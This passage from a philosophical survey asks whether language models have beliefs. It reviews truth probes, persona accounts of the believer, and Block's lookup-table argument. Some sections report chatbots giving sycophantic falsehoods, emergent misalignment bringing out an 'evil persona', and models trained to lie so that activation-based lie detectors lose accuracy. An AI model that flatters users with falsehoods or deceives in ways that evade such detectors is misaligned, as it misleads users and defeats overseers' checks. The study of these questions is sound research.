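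A fragmentation theorist can accept the probe's reading too. The correct date is present in the network, as "dreamt" is present in someone's memory, but it isn't available for the task of answering this user. A hint often makes such information available, so the researcher could also test the chatbot by asking it to list the building's construction dates before it replies. It may then correct itself.

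### Several notions of belief

Chalmers suspects that the word "belief" covers several notions, which he labels belief1, belief2 and so on, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are partly verbal. Suppose a system believes1 a claim if it is disposed to speak and act as if the claim were true in the current conversation, and believes2 a claim if it has an internal tag that marks the claim as true and meets Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. The chatbot might then believe1 that the building opened before 1970 and believe2 that it opened later. Researchers could use the first belief to predict what the chatbot will tell the user next, and the second to predict what will happen if they edit the tag.

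This is a sensible way to stop two researchers from arguing when they agree about all the facts. Some questions remain, because people also use the word "belief" to settle other matters, such as whether someone lied. A liar says something they believe is false. If the user asks whether the chatbot lied, "it did in sense 2 but not in sense 1" may be accurate, but someone still has to decide which sense matters for trusting the chatbot.

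### The model, the conversation and the character

The second response keeps the ordinary notion of belief and asks who has the belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), asks what a user is addressing when typing to a chatbot. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behavior can be interpreted as showing the corresponding belief, whether or not the system has a mind. Congdon, in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that philosophers must eventually say whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. The objection matters here because quasi-beliefs depend on behavior by definition, so a probe could never show that the chatbot lacks one.

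Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarize Chalmers's reasons for and against four candidates for what the user is talking to. The first is the model, the function that the weights define. But a model is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently across conversations. The second is the hardware. But a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. The third is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The fourth, which Chalmers prefers, is a thread. If the company switches models halfway through a conversation, the virtual instance ends but the thread continues.

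Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because of how models carry information forward. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that its attention heads can use later. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after the first hundred uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. For example, features for possible rhymes become active before Claude writes a line of poetry. A different model that took over halfway through the line would receive the words but not those vectors, and it might choose a different rhyme.

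A third kind of candidate for the believer is a character that the chatbot plays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, propose describing chatbots as playing roles, so that people can use everyday psychological words without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user gives up and then regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The character claimed to have one object in mind although nothing in the model had settled on one.

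Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives another reason not to treat the model as the believer. The bare model is a passive function from text to probabilities, and the word "belief" suits creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A simple chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full. He thinks the word becomes more fitting as developers add vision, tools and bodies, and many current systems do check web pages and run code. But the bare model remains passive, so on his view it is misleading to say that the model believes the 1973 date while the chatbot says otherwise. It would be better to say that the model encodes the date.

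Characters may also be more than pretense. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends an interpretationist realism about them, comparing them to the characters two people create in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. It locates the AI characters in the interaction between the user and the model. If that is right, a probe can never read a character's beliefs directly, because it measures only the model.

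Beckmann and Butlin instead look for characters inside the network. They reserve "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that recurs across conversations and resembles a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. Examples include the helpful assistant and a more or less evil persona. Fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, can bring out the evil persona across unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers have found directions in activation space that control such shifts.

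There may also be a persona that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had become Aura. Without changing the words of the conversation, they edited only the vectors the model had stored for its own earlier replies, moving them toward the assistant persona. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model.

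Suppose a chatbot drifts from its assistant persona to one called Aura. On the virtual instance view, one mind has changed. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, a second mind has replaced the first. On their model-persona view, Aura is a single mind that appears in every conversation where the same mechanisms are active, even if it believes something in one conversation and denies it in another. They think none of the three views can be easily dismissed. The instance-persona view makes beliefs more coherent, but it implies that the new mind starts with access to everything the old one stored.

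### Truth readings that flip during a conversation

If a conversation can change the character, it may also change a truth probe's readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions about general facts, with "yes" correct for half, and gave the model each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer token to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, then applied it to new questions at different points in several conversations.

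They summarized the readings with a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the incorrect one. If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1.5 and 0.5, it subtracts 2. A negative margin means that the probe rates incorrect answers as more factual overall.

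In Lampinen and colleagues' first conversation, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After two example questions, the margin for general facts became negative. The model presumably still knew the science after three turns, so the probe must have been tracking something like the right thing to say. The researchers therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day prompts included, still labeling answers by whether they were factually correct.

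They then replayed two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table gives the share of questions Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
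| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The retrained probe's readings changed along with the answers. Its margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin turned negative for questions about consciousness in the first and about chakras in the second. The chakras questions have clearer answers. The consciousness result is harder to interpret because it counts "no" as the correct answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, and that answer is controversial.

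Further tests narrow down the cause. The results were similar across the later layers of the network, and when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The 12B version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker effect and the 4B version showed little. Science fiction stories about a civilization inside the sun and about a conscious language model changed the readings much less than the conversations did. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings went back and forth as the speaker changed. After one exchange in which the chatbot criticized its own statements about chakras, the readings moved much of the way back, but the margin stayed negative.

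### A changed mind, a changed character or a poor probe

Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. The argument between two chatbots is the best evidence for this. Someone who has been persuaded doesn't switch back each time the other person speaks, and neither side had produced decisive new evidence. A lasting change in the model's stored beliefs is even less likely, since the weights never changed and the next conversation would start fresh.

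The other tests are less decisive than they look. People also form beliefs from things they read, so the effect of replayed scripts doesn't prove that the model was only mimicking. The weak effect of the stories doesn't distinguish a role from a belief either, because a sensible reader learns less about the sun from science fiction than from someone who seems sincere.

The probe may still be a poor one. Training on opposite-day prompts ruled out one thing it could have been tracking, but it could still be tracking what the current speaker has seriously committed itself to. The readings of such a probe would flip with each speaker in an argument but stay the same for stories and general facts, which is what happened. Whether this commitment counts as a character's belief depends on what the model does with it. The main experiments cannot show this, because they measured activations after the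 answer was already in the text. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations in a "yes" direction before the model answered. This made it say "yes" about chakras more often when there was no earlier conversation but less often after the chakras conversation, so an intervention that works in one context may do the opposite in another.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that role-play can also leave truth readings almost unchanged. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and probed it on falsehoods that each figure would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that an ether carries light. Fine-tuning the model on answers in a figure's voice made it play the part convincingly, but raised the readings on these falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. When a user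 challenged one of the falsehoods, the model defended it 14% of the time, and often took it back while staying in character.

The results differed for emergent misalignment, where training a model on bad medical advice raised its probe readings on falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Across a wider set of false claims, the model defended 56% when challenged and reasoned from 82% when answering a related question. A more thorough method of character training produced an intermediate rise of 0.12 in probe readings, but its characters defended their false beliefs 62% of the time.

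Beckmann and Butlin take Lampinen and colleagues' results as evidence that a model represents truth relative to its current persona, and Sturgeon and colleagues' results as evidence that a role such as Darwin is shallower than a persona. But the two sides of an argument about consciousness also seem to be shallow roles, and the probe's readings changed with them. A better explanation may be that Lampinen and colleagues tested topics on which the speaker had just taken a stand, whereas a prompt telling a model to be Darwin names a character without stating most of his beliefs. If so, the results are at least as consistent with a probe that tracks the speaker's commitments as with a change of believer.

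### When dividing the belief or the believer explains something

Any set of answers can be made to look coherent by dividing it finely enough. Suppose a chatbot answers twenty prompts about the Opera House, giving 1973 ten times and an earlier year ten times. A researcher had said beforehand that one fragment would control its answers whenever a user had stated an opinion and another would control the rest, and that each fragment would produce its own date nine times in ten. If all twenty answers fit, her hypothesis gave that series a probability of

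$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

A coin toss for each answer would have given it $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. A second researcher looks at the answers first and then assigns each one to whichever fragment fits. His account seems to match the series just as well, but it gave no reason to expect it. Before he saw the answers, either fragment could have controlled any prompt, so the probability of each answer was

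$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

and he did no better than the coin.

The same test applies to positing more than one believer. Dividing a model's beliefs by conversation is well motivated, because anyone can tell in advance where a conversation begins and ends, and Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs can shift as a model reasons within one. Treating personas as believers is also justified when researchers can identify them from activations and then predict how they will behave on new topics. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on medical advice changed what the model would defend about history. By contrast, if Darwin believes in the ether though the model doesn't, the character should stand by that claim, but Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned characters usually gave up such claims. Positing an extra believer in that case is mostly a way to keep the interpretation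 that someone believed what the model said.

In the Opera House case, dividing the model from the conversation can't reconcile the two kinds of evidence, because the probe read activations from the conversation in which the chatbot gave its reply. An agreeable character or a fragment could still believe the early date. But if truth readings follow the current character, as Beckmann and Butlin suggest, the probe should have classified the user's claim as true, so its actual reading is evidence against such a character. Someone who replies that the probe must have been reading the underlying model needs a way to check this, such as showing that the same probe follows the character in other conversations. The concert ticket is a simpler test. If the chatbot warns the user that the ticket is a forgery, one chatbot that knows the date and tends to agree explains everything it did, without a second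 believer or a second fragment.

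## Whether language models have an internal marker of truth that meets the standards

The Opera House example assumes a probe that can tell true statements from false ones. Researchers have been trying to build such a probe for real models since 2022. Many of their early successes depended on the kind of sentence they tested. In later experiments, they have looked for a direction in activation space that still separates true statements from false ones when the wording, the subject or the purpose of the conversation changes.

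### Probes trained on labeled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a model can be expected to track truth because this helps it predict the next words. For example, a writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by adding that people once believed this, but may follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by moving on to other planets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reproduced this in a one-layer toy model. The model was trained on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, and it developed a representation that separated true from false because this improved its predictions.

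Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took a fact from a table, such as hydrogen's atomic number, and made a false version by substituting a value from another row. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, two small models from Meta, and trained a probe on the activations at one layer. They always trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning the facts of a topic.

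At the best layer, the probes averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. For LLaMA2-7b, accuracy ranged from 92% on statements about cities to 69% on statements about chemical elements. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7b whether each statement was true, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, it was right only about 54% of the time. Its activations therefore contained information that was missing from its answers.

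The probe also measured more than the probability OPT-6.7b assigned to a sentence. The model gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. But the probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

These results are evidence of accuracy, and of some uniformity across topics. The probes did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. The best probe got 64% of these right with a cutoff of 0.5 for "true", and 71% when Azaria and Mitchell raised the cutoff to about 0.88. If a score of 0.8 means "probably true" for one set of sentences and "probably false" for another, the score isn't a credence, even if the probe ranks sentences fairly well.

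### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can label a statement as true or false only if they know which it is. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on a simple coherence requirement, that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

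For each question, such as "Did the Sydney Opera House open before 1970?", the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the model's activations for each. One of the texts is true and the other false, but they also end in different words. To remove this second difference, she subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each pair into two probabilities, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

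$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency loss}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence loss}}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, which a probe could achieve by giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss penalizes that by squaring the smaller of the two probabilities. Both losses are needed, because a probe could make the confidence loss zero by giving 0 to both answers.

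| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction is truth. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher score, which means a CCS probe can never score below 50%.

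The CCS experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a second test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions to encourage further wrong answers. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

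This is much like the Opera House case, since the context pushed the model toward false answers and the probe still recovered the true ones. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the comparison depends mainly on UnifiedQA.

### What happened when researchers added "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), the philosophers who later proposed the four standards, tried both methods on LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model. Their versions of Azaria and Mitchell's probes got 81 to 83% of scientific facts right, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

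A score of 37% is more revealing than 50% would have been, because it shows that the probe detected something correlated with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones, perhaps only the association between "earth" and "orbits the sun".

CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, even though Burns and colleagues' subtraction step should have prevented this. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that minimizing the loss can't recover a model's credences, because, as the table shows, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 gets a higher loss than one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01, even if the model is only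 60% confident.

Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question. But they compare an accurate probe to an investor who predicts stock prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The investor's predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes.

### How many things pass the consistency test

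Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS has a more general problem. Take any way of sorting questions into two groups, and let $h$ be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for questions in the other. For example, $h$ could be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters. Now suppose a probe sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

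$$L = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

A probe that answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to the rest has the lowest possible loss. The proof shows only that such a probe can exist. A linear probe might be unable to count letters, and the feature it finds in practice depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by which word they contained. Two simpler methods that also use no labels failed in the same way.

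In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. The prompts for another dataset described only her general attitude toward a topic, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on that topic.

The probes in the Alice experiment may have found a prediction about the text rather than a representation of what Alice thinks, because if everyone copies Alice, a model should predict that the next words will agree with her. Either way, the probes didn't find the truth about the review. The confident user in the Opera House conversation has the same role as Alice, so a probe trained by CCS on similar conversations might track what the user thinks.

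But these failures don't show that models lack a marker of truth. In Farquhar and colleagues' plots, the activations formed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group divided by whether the review was positive. The activations contained the information about the reviews, but the method picked out Alice's opinion because it was more prominent.

### Directions that transfer between subjects

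*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) again used labels but chose the sentences more carefully. Its dataset has simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. It also includes opposites, such as statements with "not" and pairs like "larger than" and "smaller than", which help separate truth from likelihood. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

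To find where a model might store a judgment about a whole statement, Marks and Tegmark gave it "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing activations at the city's name and at the end of the prompt changed the label, as expected. Replacing them at the end of the sentence, around the period, also changed it, and Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on activations from there.

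Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons between numbers, and these probes classified statements about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. Arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary have very little in common, so this is good evidence of uniformity. As a control, they trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and on some datasets these did worse than chance at telling truth from falsehood.

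In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" pointed opposite ways, while in the larger LLaMA-2-70B they pointed the same way. Even in the larger models, truth directions did not always align, which Herrmann and Levinstein counted as weak evidence against uniformity.

### Editing the truth direction

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the truth direction. They gave LLaMA-2 statements about Spanish words, shifted its activations along a truth direction learned from a different subject, and recorded how its labels changed. They scored the effect on a scale like that of Chen and colleagues' recovery measure, where 0 means the edit had no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones.

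In LLaMA-2-13B, one direction was learned from statements about cities, with and without "not", by taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Its effect was 0.85 when used to make false statements seem true and 0.97 when used to make true statements seem false. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same sentences had very similar accuracy, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. Two probes can therefore identify true statements about equally well even though only one has found a direction that strongly affects the model's output.

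The experiment leaves some doubt about what the edited direction represents. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, and Marks and Tegmark say they don't know why it worked so well. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the edits may have worked partly by making a statement seem more or less likely. The statements were also all uncontroversial, so the edited direction could represent what people commonly believe.

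The test is also narrow because the model only labeled statements. It doesn't show whether the same edit would change how the model performs other tasks, such as translating a Spanish menu.

### One direction for truth and one for negation

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation of why probes fail on negated sentences. It reports two relevant directions in activation space. The general truth direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-sensitive direction also separates them, but the true and false sides switch when a statement contains "not".

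Four sentences about the Opera House show how this misleads a probe. The coordinates below are invented. The general coordinate is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The polarity-sensitive coordinate is 2 if the sentence would be true without any "not", and −2 if it would be false.

| Sentence | Truth | General | Polarity-sensitive | Score, plain training | Score, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
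| It opened after 1970 | true | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| It opened before 1970 | false | −1 | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| It did not open before 1970 | true | 1 | −2 | −6 | 2 |
| It did not open after 1970 | false | −1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

A researcher can train a probe on the two plain sentences by subtracting the false sentence's activation from the true one's, which gives $(1, 2) - (-1, -2) = (2, 4)$. The probe's score is then twice the general coordinate plus four times the polarity-sensitive one, and a positive score means "true". This probe classifies both plain sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If she trains on all four sentences, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The difference is (2, 0), so the polarity-sensitive coordinate no longer affects the score and the probe classifies all four correctly.

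The size of the error depends on how strong the polarity-sensitive part is. If its coordinates are $k$ and $-k$ instead of 2 and −2, the probe with plain training gives a true negated sentence the score

$$(2)(1) + (2k)(-k) = 2 - 2k^2$$

This is negative when $k$ is above 1, zero when $k$ is 1 and positive when $k$ is below 1. The same training method can thus produce a probe that is reliably wrong about negated sentences, useless on them, or right.

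Real models seem to go through all three stages as a sentence passes through their layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Probes trained on plain facts separated other plain facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they gave nearly every false negated statement a higher score than nearly every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both plain and negated statements.

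Depth can't fully explain the negation failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Perhaps the last layers mostly choose the next token, so a judgment about the sentence is easier to read from earlier layers. If so, a researcher needs to know which layers to probe, but she can still use one method for many kinds of sentence, which is enough to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard.

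The classifier that *Truth is Universal* builds from the two directions got 94% of simple statements right. It also detected 95% of lies that models told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for CCS. The two directions appeared in models from Google and Meta. Bürger concedes that the general direction might be a combination of several simpler features that happens to track truth in the sentences tested so far. Such a combination could fail on a new kind of text, though the direction has worked on new topics, new sentence types and different punctuation.

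### How far a truth direction reaches

If the two-direction account is right, the variety of a probe's training sentences matters more than their number. Adding a thousand plain statements would not reduce the example probe's errors on sentences with "not", but adding a few negated ones would. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found this pattern with probes trained on more than 40 datasets. Adding different kinds of data considerably improved their performance on new tasks, while adding more examples mattered less.

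*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalize well across subjects, logical transformations, sentence forms and sources of knowledge. It also finds that a simple linear probe is enough when a model represents truth distinctly. So when a simple probe fails, the model may have no clear truth direction, and a more powerful probe wouldn't necessarily help.

Truth probes are less reliable on conversations than on single sentences. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones. This fits with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation can reverse a probe's readings on the topic under discussion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies role-play as another cause of failure.

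Researchers also still disagree about what the probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. If so, a probe might misclassify a falsehood that the model recalls as easily as a fact, such as a popular myth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two classes. A two-class probe has to place every claim somewhere between true and false, so it might give 0.5 both to a claim for which the model has balanced evidence and to a claim about a town the model has never encountered.

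### Sycophancy and trained lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) brings many of these results together by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work across almost every domain and some only in a narrow one. The study tested probes on truths by definition, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, and on several kinds of lying. Linear probes transferred well between most of these, but failed on sycophantic lies and on lies in settings that inverted the usual expectations.

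The angle between two probes' directions almost fully predicted how well one would work in the other's domain. A common measure of the angle is the cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the Opera House table, the truth directions for plain and negated sentences are (2, 4) and (2, −4), so their cosine is

$$\frac{(2)(2) + (4)(-4)}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{20}} = -0.6$$

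A probe trained on the plain sentences gets the negated ones backward. In the study, a version of the cosine that adjusts for how activations vary accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. The study also found that training a text predictor to be a chatbot moves the direction for sycophantic lying further from the others.

This matters for the Opera House case because the probe has to deal with sycophancy there. The researcher's probe may be 94% accurate on plain statements, but that is little evidence of its accuracy when a confident user has just asserted something false. To weigh the probe's reading against the chatbot's later behavior, she needs the probe's error rate in conversations like this one. She could train a new probe on sycophantic conversations, but it might learn to detect flattery instead of falsehood.

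The finding is consistent with models still representing the truth when they flatter. The error signal that Pandey found could survive in particular attention heads even if the direction that works for plain facts, read from the activations as a whole, no longer detects it. The model would then have the information, but its marker of truth would be less uniform than the results on plain statements suggest.

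*Did you lie?* reports a similar problem in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers trained 13 of these models to lie, and checked each model's written reasoning for evidence that it believed the opposite of what it said. They compared these models with ones that lied only because they were prompted to. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate when the lying came from training.

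The training probably changed how the models represent the falsehoods they tell, so detectors built on other cases no longer worked on them. It could instead have changed what the models believed, leaving no lie to detect, but the written reasoning is evidence against that. The results are a reason to doubt such a detector when it is used on a model that might have learned to deceive, which is where it would be most useful.

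### The evidence on each standard

The best candidate for a marker of truth is the general truth direction in the middle layers of a reasonably large model. It meets the accuracy standard well for simple facts and partly meets the other three standards.

| Standard | Evidence so far | Rating | What would raise the rating | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71–83% on new topics in 2023, and 94% on simple statements with the two-direction classifier | Strong for settled facts, unknown for disputed ones | Correct readings on popular myths that the model otherwise rejects | Readings that follow popular opinion on those myths |
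| Coherence | Probes can handle "not" with varied training or at the right layer, but consistency alone also fits features unrelated to truth | Partial | Readings on "and" and "or" sentences that obey the probability axioms without special training | Different readings for paraphrases in the layers where negation works |
| Uniformity | Good transfer between subjects, but poor transfer to long conversations, sycophantic lies and trained lying | Good across subjects, weak across situations | A probe trained only on plain facts that reliably detects sycophantic agreement | Failure on new subjects in larger models |
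| Use | Edits change TRUE and FALSE labels with effects of up to about 1, but a direction for likely text also has large effects | Partial, for one narrow task | One edit that changes labels, advice and inferences to match, when an equal shift in likelihood does not | Edits that change labels but leave advice and inferences as they were |

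## Whether internal differences matter when behavior is the same

In practice, a difference inside a language model usually shows up in its behavior if a researcher asks enough questions. Philosophers therefore test whether internal facts matter in their own right by imagining two systems that would respond identically to every possible input but work differently inside. If one has beliefs and the other doesn't, belief can't depend on behavior alone.

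### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation about anything for an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one person always responds sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far. Because it looks up the whole conversation, it can print a complaint when a user asks the same question twice.

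If a user asks when the Sydney Opera House opened, this machine can answer 1973 and handle any follow-up question. Block still concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having any thought or reason at all, and he denies that the machine has mental states.

Block calls his view psychologism, which holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. The processing doesn't have to be humanlike. If Martians held conversations and wrote journal articles but reasoned by quite different methods, Block would count them as intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as thought. He compares the lookup-table machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table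 had come into existence by accident, so relying on other people's thinking isn't the whole problem.

A machine could behave exactly as a chatbot does by looking up the chatbot's next-token probabilities, recorded in advance for every text the chatbot can take in. A truth probe wouldn't work on this machine, because the probe reads activations and the machine has only table entries.

### How large the table would be

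Block starts from an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. A more economical version of the machine stores just one reply to each thing the user might have typed so far. For a conversation with $n$ messages from the user, it needs

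$$10^{15} + 10^{30} + \dots + 10^{15n} \approx 10^{15n}$$

replies.

| Messages from the user | Replies to store |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{15}$ |
| 3 | $10^{45}$ |
| 6 | $10^{90}$ |
| 50 | $10^{750}$ |

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if each atom stored one reply, a lookup table could not cover every possible conversation of six short messages. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) lets the user type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimates that there are $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ possible first messages.

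The table for a chatbot would be no more practical. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are

$$128{,}000^{16} \approx 5 \times 10^{81}$$

texts of just 16 tokens. The model itself has 8 billion weights. It may have memorized some common exchanges, but its size alone shows that it isn't a table of this kind.

### What an interpretationist can say

One reply is that a memorizing machine doesn't matter if it can't exist. McDermott quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Alan Turing needed his conversational test of thinking to be reliable only in the actual world. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) announces a paper arguing that no memorizing machine could pass that test. Block answers that if the claim is that intelligence is sensible conversation, even a conceivable exception refutes it. He adds that if the machine breaks any laws, they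 are laws of physics, not psychology.

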